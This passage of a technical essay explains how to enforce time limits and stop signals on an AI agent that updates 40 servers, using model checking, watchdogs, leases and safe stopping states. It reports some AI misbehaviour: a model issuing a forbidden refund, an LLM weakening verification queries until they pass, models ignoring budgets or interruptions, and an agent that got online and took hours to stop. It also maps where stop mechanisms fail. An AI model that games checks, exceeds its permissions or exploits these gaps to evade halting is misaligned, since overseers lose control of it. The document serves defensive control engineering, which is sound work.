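- When the tool returns, or when x reaches 30 and the agent gives up on it, the attempt is over. The agent halts after 120 attempts and otherwise thinks again.
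- A separate clock t measures the time since the start and never restarts.

The two-hour limit becomes the query A[] (t > 7200 imply Agent.halted), which means that in every state of every possible run, the agent is halted if more than 7,200 seconds have passed. A clock can take infinitely many values, so UPPAAL handles whole ranges of values together. It then reports whether the query holds and, if not, can show a run that breaks it. If we add a retry to each tool call, for example, UPPAAL might show a run in which every call takes its full time. The first 90 attempts then take 90 × 80 = 7,200 seconds, and the agent begins another attempt.

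The model can also include an operator who may send a stop signal at any moment. Suppose the harness checks for a signal only between attempts. The longest wait, when the signal arrives just after an attempt begins, is 50 seconds without retries and 80 with them, so the retry breaks the 60-second limit as well. The model checker finds this because it covers every moment at which the signal could arrive, whereas a tester would have to send the signal early in an unusually slow attempt.

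*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real timing mistake that a model checker caught. In a model of a conveyor belt, a piston is meant to push each black box aside 75 time units after a sensor detects it. The model had only one timer, so a second black box could reset it before the first reached the piston, and the first box went past. Giving each box its own timer solved the problem. An agent that runs several tools at once with only one timer for them would have the same fault.

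The number of possible runs grows quickly with the size of the model. With five black boxes, Dolog and colleagues' check in UPPAAL ran out of time. It took three seconds once they specified that the boxes were interchangeable. If an agent updates many servers in parallel, treating the servers as interchangeable might also speed up the check.

A query can also hold because of a mistake in the model. Suppose the engineer forgets to include the move that lets the agent give up on a hung tool. In the model, the agent cannot wait longer than 30 seconds but has no way to stop waiting, so time cannot advance. The clock t never reaches 7,200 in such a run, so the query holds, even though the real agent would wait forever.

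A second query, `A[] (deadlock imply Agent.halted)`, catches this error. It means that only a halted agent may have no further moves. Dolog and colleagues used a query of the same form for the conveyor belt. But avoiding deadlock alone doesn't limit how long anything takes. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) guarantees that a group of agents never deadlocks, but leaves for future work the problem of model calls that never return.

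In UPPAAi, a language model writes the automata and queries, and UPPAAL checks them. Dolog and colleagues warn that the language model may write a query that holds trivially, or weaken one until it passes. They recommend trusting a query only after it has failed on deliberately broken automata. For the server agent, we could raise the tool limit from 30 seconds to 50, which allows runs of 8,400 seconds, and confirm that the first query fails. The engineer needs both checks because this test would not reveal the missing move, since a tool that returns at the last moment can also make the run too long.

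UPPAAL proves that no run of the model breaks the requirement. The proof applies to the real harness only if the harness matches the model. If the harness's timer checks the tool only once a minute, a tool call can last far longer than the 30 seconds allowed in the model.

### How Linux checks programs before running them

Linux has checked programs for termination on a large scale, and the results show how weak a guarantee of termination can become. The eBPF feature lets users add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A program that hangs in the kernel can stall the whole machine, so a *verifier* inspects every eBPF program before the kernel runs it.

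As Sahu and Williams explain in *When BPF programs need to die*, the verifier makes sure that a program's control flow has no cycles, and it limits the number of instructions. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the limit as 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and one million for privileged ones. If no instruction can run twice, limiting the program's length also limits its running time. A processor that executes a billion instructions per second can run a million in a millisecond.

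But programmers wanted loops, and the kernel's developers found ways to allow them. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier accepts loops whose limits it can work out. Programs can also call *helper functions*, which are ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't inspect. One of them, bpf_loop, repeats part of the program a given number of times.

In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) nested calls to the bpf_loop function to write a program that the verifier accepted but that ran for 800 seconds. The program held a kernel lock the whole time, long enough to cause stalls. They calculated that a version with more nesting could run for millions of years.

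Nesting has this effect because it multiplies the repetitions. If three nested loops each repeat a million times, the innermost instruction runs 10¹⁸ times, which takes about 32 years at a billion per second. A fourth loop raises this to 32 million years. Such a program is guaranteed to terminate, but the guarantee has no practical value. *Safe and Efficient Remote Application Code Execution on Disaggregated NVM Storage* (2020) had already warned that guaranteeing termination would not be enough for eBPF, because a program might still take a very long time.

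Jia and colleagues argue that a better verifier would not solve the problem, because so much of the work happens in helper functions. The version of Linux they studied had 249 helper functions, and about a third of them called at least 500 other kernel functions. In 2021 and 2022, developers fixed 18 security-related bugs in helper functions and 22 in the verifier itself.

One proposal is to stop programs while they run, using mechanisms such as a watchdog timer, instead of verifying them beforehand. A program that the kernel kills halfway may still hold locks or other resources, so the proposed design records everything the program has acquired so that trusted code can release it. The verifier avoids this problem for any program it rejects, since the program never starts.

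The server agent's tools correspond to the helper functions. The proof that the harness makes at most 120 attempts doesn't cover what happens inside a tool call, and a tool that runs any command the model writes can run any loop. The 30-second limit has to stop the command itself, because otherwise the command may keep running after the harness stops waiting.

### Counting instructions as a program runs

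Another way to limit a program, called metering, is to count the instructions it executes and stop it when the count reaches a set limit. Metering requires no proof in advance, and the program may contain any loop.

Ethereum, a blockchain on which thousands of computers run the same programs, charges "gas" for each operation. The user sets a gas limit for every transaction. If the program reaches the limit, the network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee. Wasmtime, which runs programs in the portable WebAssembly format, has an optional allowance called fuel that works similarly.

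Unlike running time, an instruction count is the same on every computer, which a blockchain needs because all its computers must agree on whether a program ran out of gas. But the count doesn't include time spent waiting. A WebAssembly program can call functions provided by the system around it, and ten minutes spent in such a function may use hardly any fuel. Wasmtime can also interrupt a program after a set time, but the interruption takes effect only once the program's own code is running again. Ethereum doesn't have this problem because its programs cannot wait for anything outside the blockchain.

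A token budget for an agent is a form of metering and has the same weakness, because an installer that hangs for a day uses no tokens.

### Deadlines for delegated work

An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents, which then need time limits too. Suppose agents can start helpers down to five levels below the first agent, and each agent gets two hours from when it starts. The first agent can start a helper just before its time runs out, that helper can do the same, and so on through a chain of six agents. The work then lasts almost 12 hours, though no agent exceeds its limit. Without a limit on depth, the chain can continue forever.

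Passing down one absolute deadline restores the two-hour limit. If the first agent starts at 12:00, all 63 agents must halt by 14:00, whenever they started. If a helper also has a shorter limit of its own, its deadline is its parent's deadline or its own start time plus that limit, whichever is earlier. The harness has to set these deadlines, because an agent that set them could give its helpers more time.

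Absolute deadlines depend on accurate clocks. If a helper's clock is 30 seconds slow, the helper halts 30 seconds late. The harness could instead pass on the time remaining, such as "3,000 seconds", which doesn't require the machines' clocks to agree. But the countdown begins only when the message arrives, so each level adds a delay. If a message can take ten seconds, the total delay over five levels can reach 50 seconds.

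Agents also need time to collect their helpers' results. If each needs a minute for this, the deadlines have to be a minute earlier at every level. The helpers at the bottom must then halt by 13:55.

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose giving every agent a contract before it starts that sets its budget, time limit and conditions for success. They describe a system from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, which cost $47,000. All eight agent frameworks they compared offered timeouts and iteration limits, but none had rules for dividing a budget among helpers.

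Under Ye and Tan's rule, all the agents together may not use more than the total budget. This suits tokens and money but not deadlines. Two agents that work side by side for an hour use two hours of computing time, but only one hour passes on the clock, so dividing the remaining time between them would be needlessly strict. But an agent that waits overnight for a reply uses almost no computing time and can still miss a deadline by hours.

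Each contract has a start time and a duration, and Ye and Tan write that agents cannot exceed their own constraints when they delegate. But their formal rule for delegation covers only resources. A builder who adopts these contracts should add a rule that a helper's deadline (its start time plus its duration) is never later than its parent's.

Their experiments mostly measured token use. On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90 percent fewer tokens and solved 52.9 percent, compared with 60 percent for agents without contracts. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss. Another experiment set time limits on 50 logic puzzles. Agents with 30 seconds solved 70 percent and ran out of time on 26 percent, while agents with 90 seconds solved 86 percent and ran out of time on 10 percent. The agents with more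 time also had a higher reasoning setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra time helped.

Telling the agent its limit isn't enough. Ye and Tan cite earlier research that found models often exceed a tight token budget stated in their instructions. Their contracts therefore also rely on a program outside the agent. Between actions, this program checks the budget and the elapsed time. An agent can still exceed a limit during a single action. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it.

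The same can happen with time. If the harness checks the clock at 7,199 seconds and allows another attempt, that attempt can last until 7,249 seconds. The harness should therefore start an attempt only if enough time is left for the longest possible attempt. Without retries, the longest attempt takes 50 seconds, so the server agent must not begin one after 7,150 seconds.

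## Enforcing time limits and stop signals while the system runs

The server agent must not begin an attempt after 7,150 seconds, and its harness must abandon a model call after 20 seconds and a tool call after 30. A program has to enforce these time limits during the run, and any such program is limited in what it can do.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness with Bowen Alpern, studied monitors that watch a system step by step and can intervene only by ending the run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the trace so far, and when it rejects a trace, it also rejects every continuation. It can therefore enforce a property only if every violation shows up after a finite part of the run, as it does with a safety property.

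But such a monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Finished within 7,200 seconds" is a safety property because it has a deadline, but ending the run never helps to enforce it, since the remaining servers would not get the update. "Halted within 7,200 seconds" is enforceable because ending the run puts the system in the required state.

| Requirement on the server agent | Can a monitor that only refuses actions or ends runs enforce it? |
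|---|---|
| At most three attempts per server | Yes, by refusing the fourth |
| Halted within 7,200 seconds | Yes, if it starts early enough |
| Halted within 60 seconds of a stop signal | Yes, if it learns of the signal in time |
| Halted until somebody releases it | Yes, if it keeps running after the halt and controls restarts |
| Finished within 7,200 seconds | No |

The monitor has to start shutting the agent down before the time limit because it can refuse a command but can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by David Basin and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. If killing all the agent's processes takes up to ten seconds, the monitor must begin at 7,190 seconds to meet the 7,200-second limit. The last moment to start a 50-second attempt then moves from 7,150 seconds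 to 7,140.

*Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, studies more powerful monitors that can also insert actions or delay them. Such a monitor could run a repair script on server 18 after a halt. It still couldn't make an installation succeed on a broken disk, so it can't guarantee that the system finishes on time.

### Checking each action before it runs

Most enforcement for AI agents works by refusing actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, from December 2025, presents a monitor called Agent-C. A developer gives it rules about tool calls, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". The rules can also refer to the data behind the tools, for example whether the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks a call while the model is still writing it:

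1. It reads the partly written text as a proposed tool call.
2. It looks up any data that the rules mention.
3. It translates the rules into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether such formulas can be true, determines whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule.
4. If so, Agent-C makes the model write that part again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.
5. It continues until the model produces an allowed call or reaches a retry limit.

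Commercial providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next token, so with their models Agent-C rejects and regenerates pieces larger than a single token. For both kinds of model, it guarantees that the trace obeys the rules after every step, whatever the model proposes.

The tests used simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score for following the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent, and GPT-5's from 83.7 to 100. Open models averaged 37.8 percent with no monitor and 73.8 percent with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's output. They averaged 82.3 percent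 with AgentSpec, which checks actions against written rules, and 100 percent with Agent-C.

The design guarantees a perfect score if the software has no bugs and the formal rules match the written policy, so the result is evidence that both conditions held in two fairly simple settings. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules, which is more informative. Their completion rate rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. This doesn't show that the agents became more skilful, because a task completed by breaking a rule earned no credit, but it does show that refusing their calls didn't leave them stuck often enough to cancel the benefit.

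Every check takes time, and the AI system has to write again after every refusal. A solver can also take very long on a difficult formula, so it needs its own time limit. If the solver reaches that limit, the monitor should refuse the call.

An engineer could use Agent-C to meet part of a stop requirement by adding a condition to every tool that forbids calls once the stop signal has arrived. That would prevent new actions but wouldn't end an installer that is already running. The model would also keep proposing calls, and Agent-C would keep rejecting them, until the retry limit. Since "halted" requires the model to produce no output for the task, the harness would still have to end the loop.

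Blocking an agent's action works much better than telling the agent not to take it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents multi-step projects and had a simulated user cancel some steps and ask for others again partway through. A run counted as a success only if the agent handled every request correctly. Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38 percent of runs when it had only the conversation to go by. An accurate checklist of what was done, blocked or cancelled raised this to 55 percent, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84 percent. Adding a gate that refused any action that didn't fit the state of the project raised it to 98 percent.

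In one run, the model's output included the fact that the checklist marked a step as done, but the model then repeated the step. The gate makes such lapses harmless. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, with the gate in place, even a trivial program that attempts every step the user mentions would score 99 percent. When the same model reasoned at each turn, the gate was no longer significantly better than direct instructions, so stronger models may need it less for ordinary mistakes.

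A gate still depends on the information it receives. On another benchmark, where the right moment to act depended on interpreting free text, a gate that enforced a language model's interpretation made a smaller agent do worse than it did without help. A gate for stop signals needs simpler information, namely whether someone has sent one. It typically fails when the signal never arrives, so it keeps allowing every action.

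### Watchdog timers

A gate has nothing to refuse while an installer hangs, so the harness also needs a timer that runs whatever the agent does.

Engineers have long put watchdog timers in devices that nobody can restart by hand. In a typical design, a small circuit counts down from, say, two seconds and restarts the processor if the main program doesn't reset the count before it reaches zero. Some versions also restart the processor if the program resets the count too early, because a program stuck in a tight loop may reset it thousands of times a second.

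For the server agent, the harness could report to a watchdog after each call. No call may last longer than 30 seconds, so 40 seconds without a report means that something is wrong. The main loop should send the report itself. Programmers sometimes send it from a background thread for convenience, but that thread keeps reporting even when the main loop hangs.

An ordinary watchdog can't enforce the two-hour limit because it resets every time the agent reports, so an agent that repeats the same useless command every ten seconds never triggers it. The limit needs a second timer that starts once and that nothing can reset. A watchdog is also unsuitable because it restarts the system to restore service. That was sensible for NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander, whose computer repeatedly reset itself in 1997 when an important task missed its deadline, but an agent that has been forced to halt must stay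 halted until somebody releases it.

The timer also has to be separate from what it stops. If it is part of the harness, one fault can disable both:

- The harness hangs, and the timer's code never runs.
- The harness crashes at 5,000 seconds, a supervisor program restarts it, and the timer begins again from zero.
- The model requests a command that kills the harness's processes, perhaps while trying to free some memory.

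A separate process under another user account survives all of these, as long as the agent has no administrator rights. It doesn't survive a crash of the whole machine, but a timer on a second machine does.

The timer must be able to end a process that doesn't respond to a request to stop. On Linux, a program can ignore the signal SIGTERM but not SIGKILL. Killing a process such as an installer doesn't end the programs it started, so the harness should start each tool in a control group, a Linux feature that allows a process and all its descendants to be killed together. Even then, a process waiting for a faulty disk may not end until the disk responds, and the agent isn't halted until that process ends.

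Moving the timer to another machine means it has to send its command over a network, which may be down.

### Leases

A lease makes an agent halt unless a message arrives, whereas an ordinary stop signal lets it continue unless one arrives. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the idea in *Leases* (1989) for a different purpose. Their file server let other computers keep copies of a file and needed their approval to change it. If one of those computers crashed, the server could have waited forever for its approval. Each lease therefore gave a computer this right of approval for only a few seconds unless the computer renewed it, which limited the server's wait to that time.

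For the server agent, a lease service on a separate machine gives the harness permission to act for 30 seconds at a time. The harness requests a renewal every five seconds and checks the lease before every call. To stop the agent, an operator sets the service to refuse further renewals. The agent also halts if the network between the service and the harness fails, because no renewal arrives.

The lease puts an upper limit on stop latency, which we can calculate from the worst case:

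- At 900 seconds, the service renews the lease until 930. A moment later, the operator sends the stop signal.
- The harness's clock has fallen one second behind, so by that clock the lease lapses at 931. Just before then, the harness starts a tool call.
- The tool call takes its full 30 seconds and ends at 961.

The agent halts 61 seconds after the signal and misses its limit by one second. In general, the worst-case delay is the lease length plus the clock error plus the longest action that can be in progress. With a 20-second lease, this delay is 20 + 1 + 30 = 51 seconds.

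Instead of shortening the lease, the harness can kill the running action when the lease lapses, though this may leave a server half updated. Or it can start an action only if the lease has enough time left for the action to finish. No action then outlasts the lease, so the 30 seconds no longer add to the total.

| Lease | What happens to a running action | Longest time to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | It finishes | 30 + 1 + 30 = 61 seconds |
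| 20 seconds | It finishes | 20 + 1 + 30 = 51 seconds |
| 30 seconds | The harness kills it within 5 seconds | 30 + 1 + 5 = 36 seconds |
| 45 seconds | It finishes, but starts only if the lease covers it | 45 + 1 = 46 seconds |

The last option halts the agent sooner than the 20-second lease does and tolerates much longer network failures, but it needs a reliable time limit for each action before the action starts.

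These sums are right only if every tool call ends within 30 seconds. If the harness enforces that limit by sending a command to server 18, a network failure can block the command and leave the installer running. The 30-second timer therefore has to run on server 18 itself.

The one-second clock error is a reasonable assumption because ordinary computer clocks drift by far less than that in half a minute. The service and the harness don't have to agree on the time of day, because the harness can count 30 seconds from the moment it asked for the renewal. It shouldn't count from the moment the reply arrived, since the reply may have been delayed. The greater danger is that the operating system suspends the harness for, say, 20 seconds just after it has checked the lease, so that it resumes and acts on a permission that has lapsed. To prevent this, each of the 40 servers can also check the lease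 and refuse any command that arrives after it has expired.

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not a computer that ignores a lease's expiry, so the agent must not be able to alter the program that checks the lease.

A lease also leaves one network failure uncovered. If the operator's console can't reach the lease service, the stop signal never arrives and the service keeps renewing the agent's lease. The company can fix this with a second lease, which lets the service renew the agent's lease only while it is receiving messages from the console. But the delays add up to 62 seconds with a 10-second lease for the service, a 20-second lease for the agent, a second of clock error for each, and a 30-second action.

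### The price of false stops

A short lease halts the agent more often when nobody wanted it to stop, because failures tend to come together. When a network switch restarts, every renewal request fails until it is back. A 22-second outage will always end a 20-second lease but never a 30-second one. Independent losses of single messages hardly matter. If the network loses one request in 100 this way, the chance that four in a row fail is one in 100 million.

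If such an outage happens once a week, a two-hour run has about a 1.2 percent chance of encountering one. A company with 500 of these runs a week, spread over all hours, would have about six false stops a week. The lease service also adds a single point of failure, because a fault in it halts every agent at once. Running several copies of the service helps, but the copies must agree on which agents have been stopped. Otherwise, one copy may renew a lease that an operator has just ended through another.

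A false stop does less harm when the work can easily resume. OpenAI has a monitor for long-running models that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. With a lease, the agent could even resume automatically when the network returns, but that would violate the current requirement that only an authorised person may release a halted agent. The company could relax the rule and let the lease service release the agent if nobody has sent a stop signal. It would then have to ensure that the service never loses a stop signal, even when the service restarts.

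Some researchers want the chips that run AI systems to have something like a lease. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes that a chip's built-in software restrict the chip when its licence runs out, until the owner installs a new one. A regulator would sign each licence with a secret key so that the owner couldn't forge it. The chip wouldn't need a network connection, because the owner could deliver the licence as a file. This could stop a data centre whose owner ignores every order to shut down, as long as the owner can't tamper with the chip. But if a licence lasts 30 days, the stop latency can be as long as 30 days. With one-minute licences, every chip would depend on constant renewal, and anyone who blocked the renewals could shut down all the chips at once.

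### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI's Control Room works much like a lease and can halt the model output of the company's research workloads within 35 seconds. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, the monitoring system stops a job by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and ultimately wants stops to be immediate.

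Control Room also denies requests by default. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the models reject all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. OpenAI has accepted that a fault in this one system can stop a large part of its research, but such a fault can't leave the models running without a stop system. By November 2026, Control Room covered all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research. Its public products have a separate shutdown procedure.

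The same system would be slightly too slow for the 40 servers. If the model's last output arrives 35 seconds after the stop signal and triggers a 30-second tool call, the agent halts 65 seconds after the signal.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job, and reaching that decision can take far longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the monitoring system picks up worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

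This rule also denies by default, since the teams need proof to let the activity continue but not to pause it. People have to carry it out, though, and if every stage takes as long as the targets allow, the halt comes an hour and 35 seconds after the monitoring system detects the activity. Control Room accounts for about one percent of that time, so a faster cache would barely shorten it. The monitor could shorten it a lot by pausing jobs directly, which 凤凰网 reports it can now do when the risk is high enough.

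In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, a staff member acknowledged an alert three minutes after it came. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and roughly 150 minutes passed between the alert and the moment when employees shut the run down manually. These times come from OpenAI's own incident report, which Stan (2026) summarises in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. If the alert was of the highest priority, the August rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

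The requirement "halted within 60 seconds of a stop signal" could hold throughout such an incident, because it applies only once someone sends the signal. A company that relies on alerts also needs a requirement that starts at the alert. With OpenAI's figures of 30 minutes and 35 seconds, this would be G(alert → F≤1835 (halted ∨ cleared)), where *cleared* means that an authorised person has judged the alert to be false.

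A monitor can enforce this requirement, since halting the system satisfies it. The alert starts a timer, which sends the stop signal after 30 minutes unless somebody clears the alert first. The company might allow ten minutes for the server agent, since its whole run lasts only two hours. If nobody has cleared the alert by then, the lease service stops renewing the agent's 20-second lease, and the agent halts within another 51 seconds.

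## Stopping in a safe state and handing control back

With a 20-second lease, the server agent halts within 51 seconds of a stop signal. But a halted agent can't repair a half-finished update, so killing an installer partway through may leave server 18 with a mix of old-version and new-version files, and unable to start.

### Safe stopping states

A *safe stopping state* is one in which the system can remain halted without causing harm. During a software update, for example, a server is in such a state if it is running either the old version or the new one, but not a mixture of the two.

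This gives a stronger requirement than halting on time. From every state it can reach, the system must be able to get to a safe stopping state within the time allowed, because the stop signal can come at any moment.

To check the requirement, an engineer can list the states and work out the longest time from each one to safety. For one server, the list might look like this:

| State of the server | Quickest way to a safe stopping state | Longest time |
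|---|---|---|
| Old version running, new one downloaded | Already safe | 0 seconds |
| Old version shut down, files unchanged | Restart the old version | 5 seconds |
| Some files replaced | Restore the old files and restart | 25 seconds |
| All files replaced, new version not started | Start the new version | 10 seconds |
| New version running | Already safe | 0 seconds |

The largest number, 25 seconds, is the one that matters. In the fourth state, completing the update is quicker than undoing it.

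Now suppose the update also converts a database to a new format, which takes 300 seconds and can't be reversed once it starts. If a stop signal arrived just after the start, the server would need about 300 seconds to reach a safe state. The engineer could have the installer convert a copy while the old database stays in use, or have the harness block the conversion. The requirement therefore restricts what the agent may do even in runs where nobody sends a stop signal.

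Updating several servers at once can cause the same problem. If a stop interrupts five updates and one program repairs the servers one at a time, the last server is safe only after 125 seconds.

A state may be safe only for a limited time. Server 18 can run the old version overnight, but leaving it that way for a month would be dangerous if the update fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. The company should decide how long each stopping state is acceptable and who has to act before that time runs out.

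### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the robot arm manufacturer Universal Robots, describes them. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, but each category has a fairly close counterpart among the ways to stop an agent.

| Category | What happens to a machine | Counterpart for an AI agent |
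|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its power goes off immediately | The harness kills every process and revokes the agent's credentials at once |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then its power goes off | The work reaches a safe stopping state, then the harness kills the processes and revokes the credentials |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The agent pauses at a safe point and keeps its processes and credentials |

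Cutting the power can make a machine's movements less predictable. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm keeps to its programmed path in a category 1 stop but may leave it in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. Killing an agent's processes is similarly unpredictable, since it leaves the servers in a state that depends on which command was running.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a sensor manufacturer, explains that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping a machine when there is danger. Category 2 is not, and is only for changing the operating mode. A machine that still has power might start moving again because of a fault. A paused agent likewise still has its credentials, and a stray message could set it going. Pausing is fine if an operator wants to look over the agent's work, but not if the operator suspects that an attacker controls it.

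A category 1 stop needs a rule for when to cut the power. Universal Robots' arms lose power as soon as they stand still. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, gives a delay of about one second. A rule based only on standstill would never cut the power to an arm that kept moving. An agent's clean-up can also hang, so a category 1 stop for an agent needs a timer that switches to category 0 when it expires.

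### Cleaning up after the server agent

The worst case for the 40 servers is a tool call that reaches its 30-second limit. The harness then kills the installer 51 seconds after the stop signal, when it has replaced some of the files. Undoing the half-finished update takes another 25 seconds, so server 18 is not safe until 76 seconds after the signal. That is too late if the 60-second limit includes the clean-up.

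The company could loosen the agent's limit to 90 seconds and let the agent repair the server itself. This needs little new code, since the agent already has the tools and the history of what it was doing. But the operator may have sent the signal because the agent was behaving badly, and the agent would keep its access to the servers for longer. Choosing how to make the repair also requires another model call, which can take 20 seconds. That would bring the total to 51 + 20 + 25 = 96 seconds, over the 90-second limit.

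A better design keeps the agent's 60-second limit and gives the clean-up to a separate program, which must finish within 90 seconds of the stop signal. The clean-up program contains no language model. It looks up which server the agent was updating, restores the old files and restarts the old version. In the worst case it finishes 76 seconds after the stop signal, with 14 seconds to spare. The agent did not start this program, so the agent counts as halted while the program runs. Because the program always performs the same few steps, an engineer can prove that it ends and can test it on every state in the list.

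The arrangement has several conditions:

- Before each attempt, the harness copies the old files and records which server it is about to change. If it made the record afterwards, a crash in between could leave a damaged server that the clean-up program didn't know about. The copying has to fit into the ten seconds per attempt that the two-hour budget leaves for such work.
- The clean-up program waits until the installer has ended, since otherwise both could write to the same files. This is why the 51 and 25 seconds add up instead of overlapping.
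- The program runs under its own account, and the agent cannot change either the program or the saved files.
- If a disk breaks during the repair, the program stops sending customers' requests to that server and alerts an engineer. This is a safe stopping state as long as the other 39 servers can handle the load.

The company could fit everything into 60 seconds by killing the installer as soon as the lease lapses. With a 20-second lease, one second of clock error, five seconds to kill the process and 25 to repair the server, the total is 51 seconds. But then any stop during an installation, including the false stops that network failures cause, would leave a server in need of repair. If the installer gets its full 30 seconds, it will usually finish and leave nothing to undo.

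The clean-up program must also run when the two-hour limit halts the agent. If the agent halts at 7,200 seconds, server 18 may not be safe until 7,225 seconds. A company that needs every server working at the two-hour mark must halt the agent 25 seconds earlier.

### Work that a model has to cut short

If an engineer lets the model wrap up before it halts, perhaps by writing the repair commands or a note for whoever takes over, experiments suggest that the quality of this work will be unreliable. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) mainly tested three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on mathematics and programming problems. They recorded how long each model reasoned about a problem without interruption, then cut the reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 percent of that length and made the model answer.

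Earlier cut-offs mostly gave worse answers. The models also often kept reasoning inside the final answer after the cut-off, which on harder problems could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks they reasoned in the code comments, one of which reads "So I'm stuck again." Requiring a fixed answer format shortened the replies to mathematics problems but made them less accurate. It had little effect on the programming tasks.

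This behaviour could use up the whole stop limit. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 300-token final answer takes six seconds, but a 3,000-token one takes 60. To halt the model on time, the harness has to end the model's output, not just tell it to stop thinking.

Asking a model to hurry also had mixed results. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30 percent on harder ones, because the models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately. In one example, GPT-OSS was calculating the chance that the winner of a lottery prize had won the grand prize, and had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize. When asked to hurry, it answered 1/105 instead of 1/115. If the request came near the end, some models wrote more than they would have without it.

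In other trials, the interruption changed the problem itself, and accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the change came late. Some models doubted that the change was genuine and went on solving the original problem. Adding a sentence, worded as the model's own thought, confirming that the user had sent the change removed this effect on the easier mathematics problems but not on the hardest. These results are a reason not to rely on typing "stop after server 20" into an agent's conversation, although a change to a mathematics problem is only loosely comparable.

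Wu and colleagues could not interrupt the leading commercial models in the same way, because their providers don't allow outsiders to intervene during reasoning. They also tested single answers rather than agents with tools. Larger models may cope better, but among three sizes of Qwen3, the larger models handled cut-offs better mainly on the hardest mathematics problems. Until there is better evidence, an engineer should assume that an interrupted model's last output may be wrong. The note for the person who takes over should come from the harness's records, which contain the last completed step regardless of what the model was writing when it was interrupted.

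### How a car hands control back

Unlike the server agent, which can halt and wait for instructions, a car on a motorway has to keep driving while it asks the driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how this handover should work in cars with automated lane keeping, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

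Under that version, the system must constantly check that someone is there to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The system must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

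The handover then goes as follows:

1. The system gives a *transition demand*, a request to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it shouldn't normally stop the car during this phase.
3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes a vibration or similar physical signal.
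4. If the driver takes hold of the steering wheel and is watching the road, the system switches off and the driver has control.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a standstill. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.
6. During the manoeuvre, the hazard lights flash and the system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure.

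A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a hard shoulder. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may still be its own lane.

After the stop, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without input from a person. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. The same rule keeps the server agent halted until somebody releases it.

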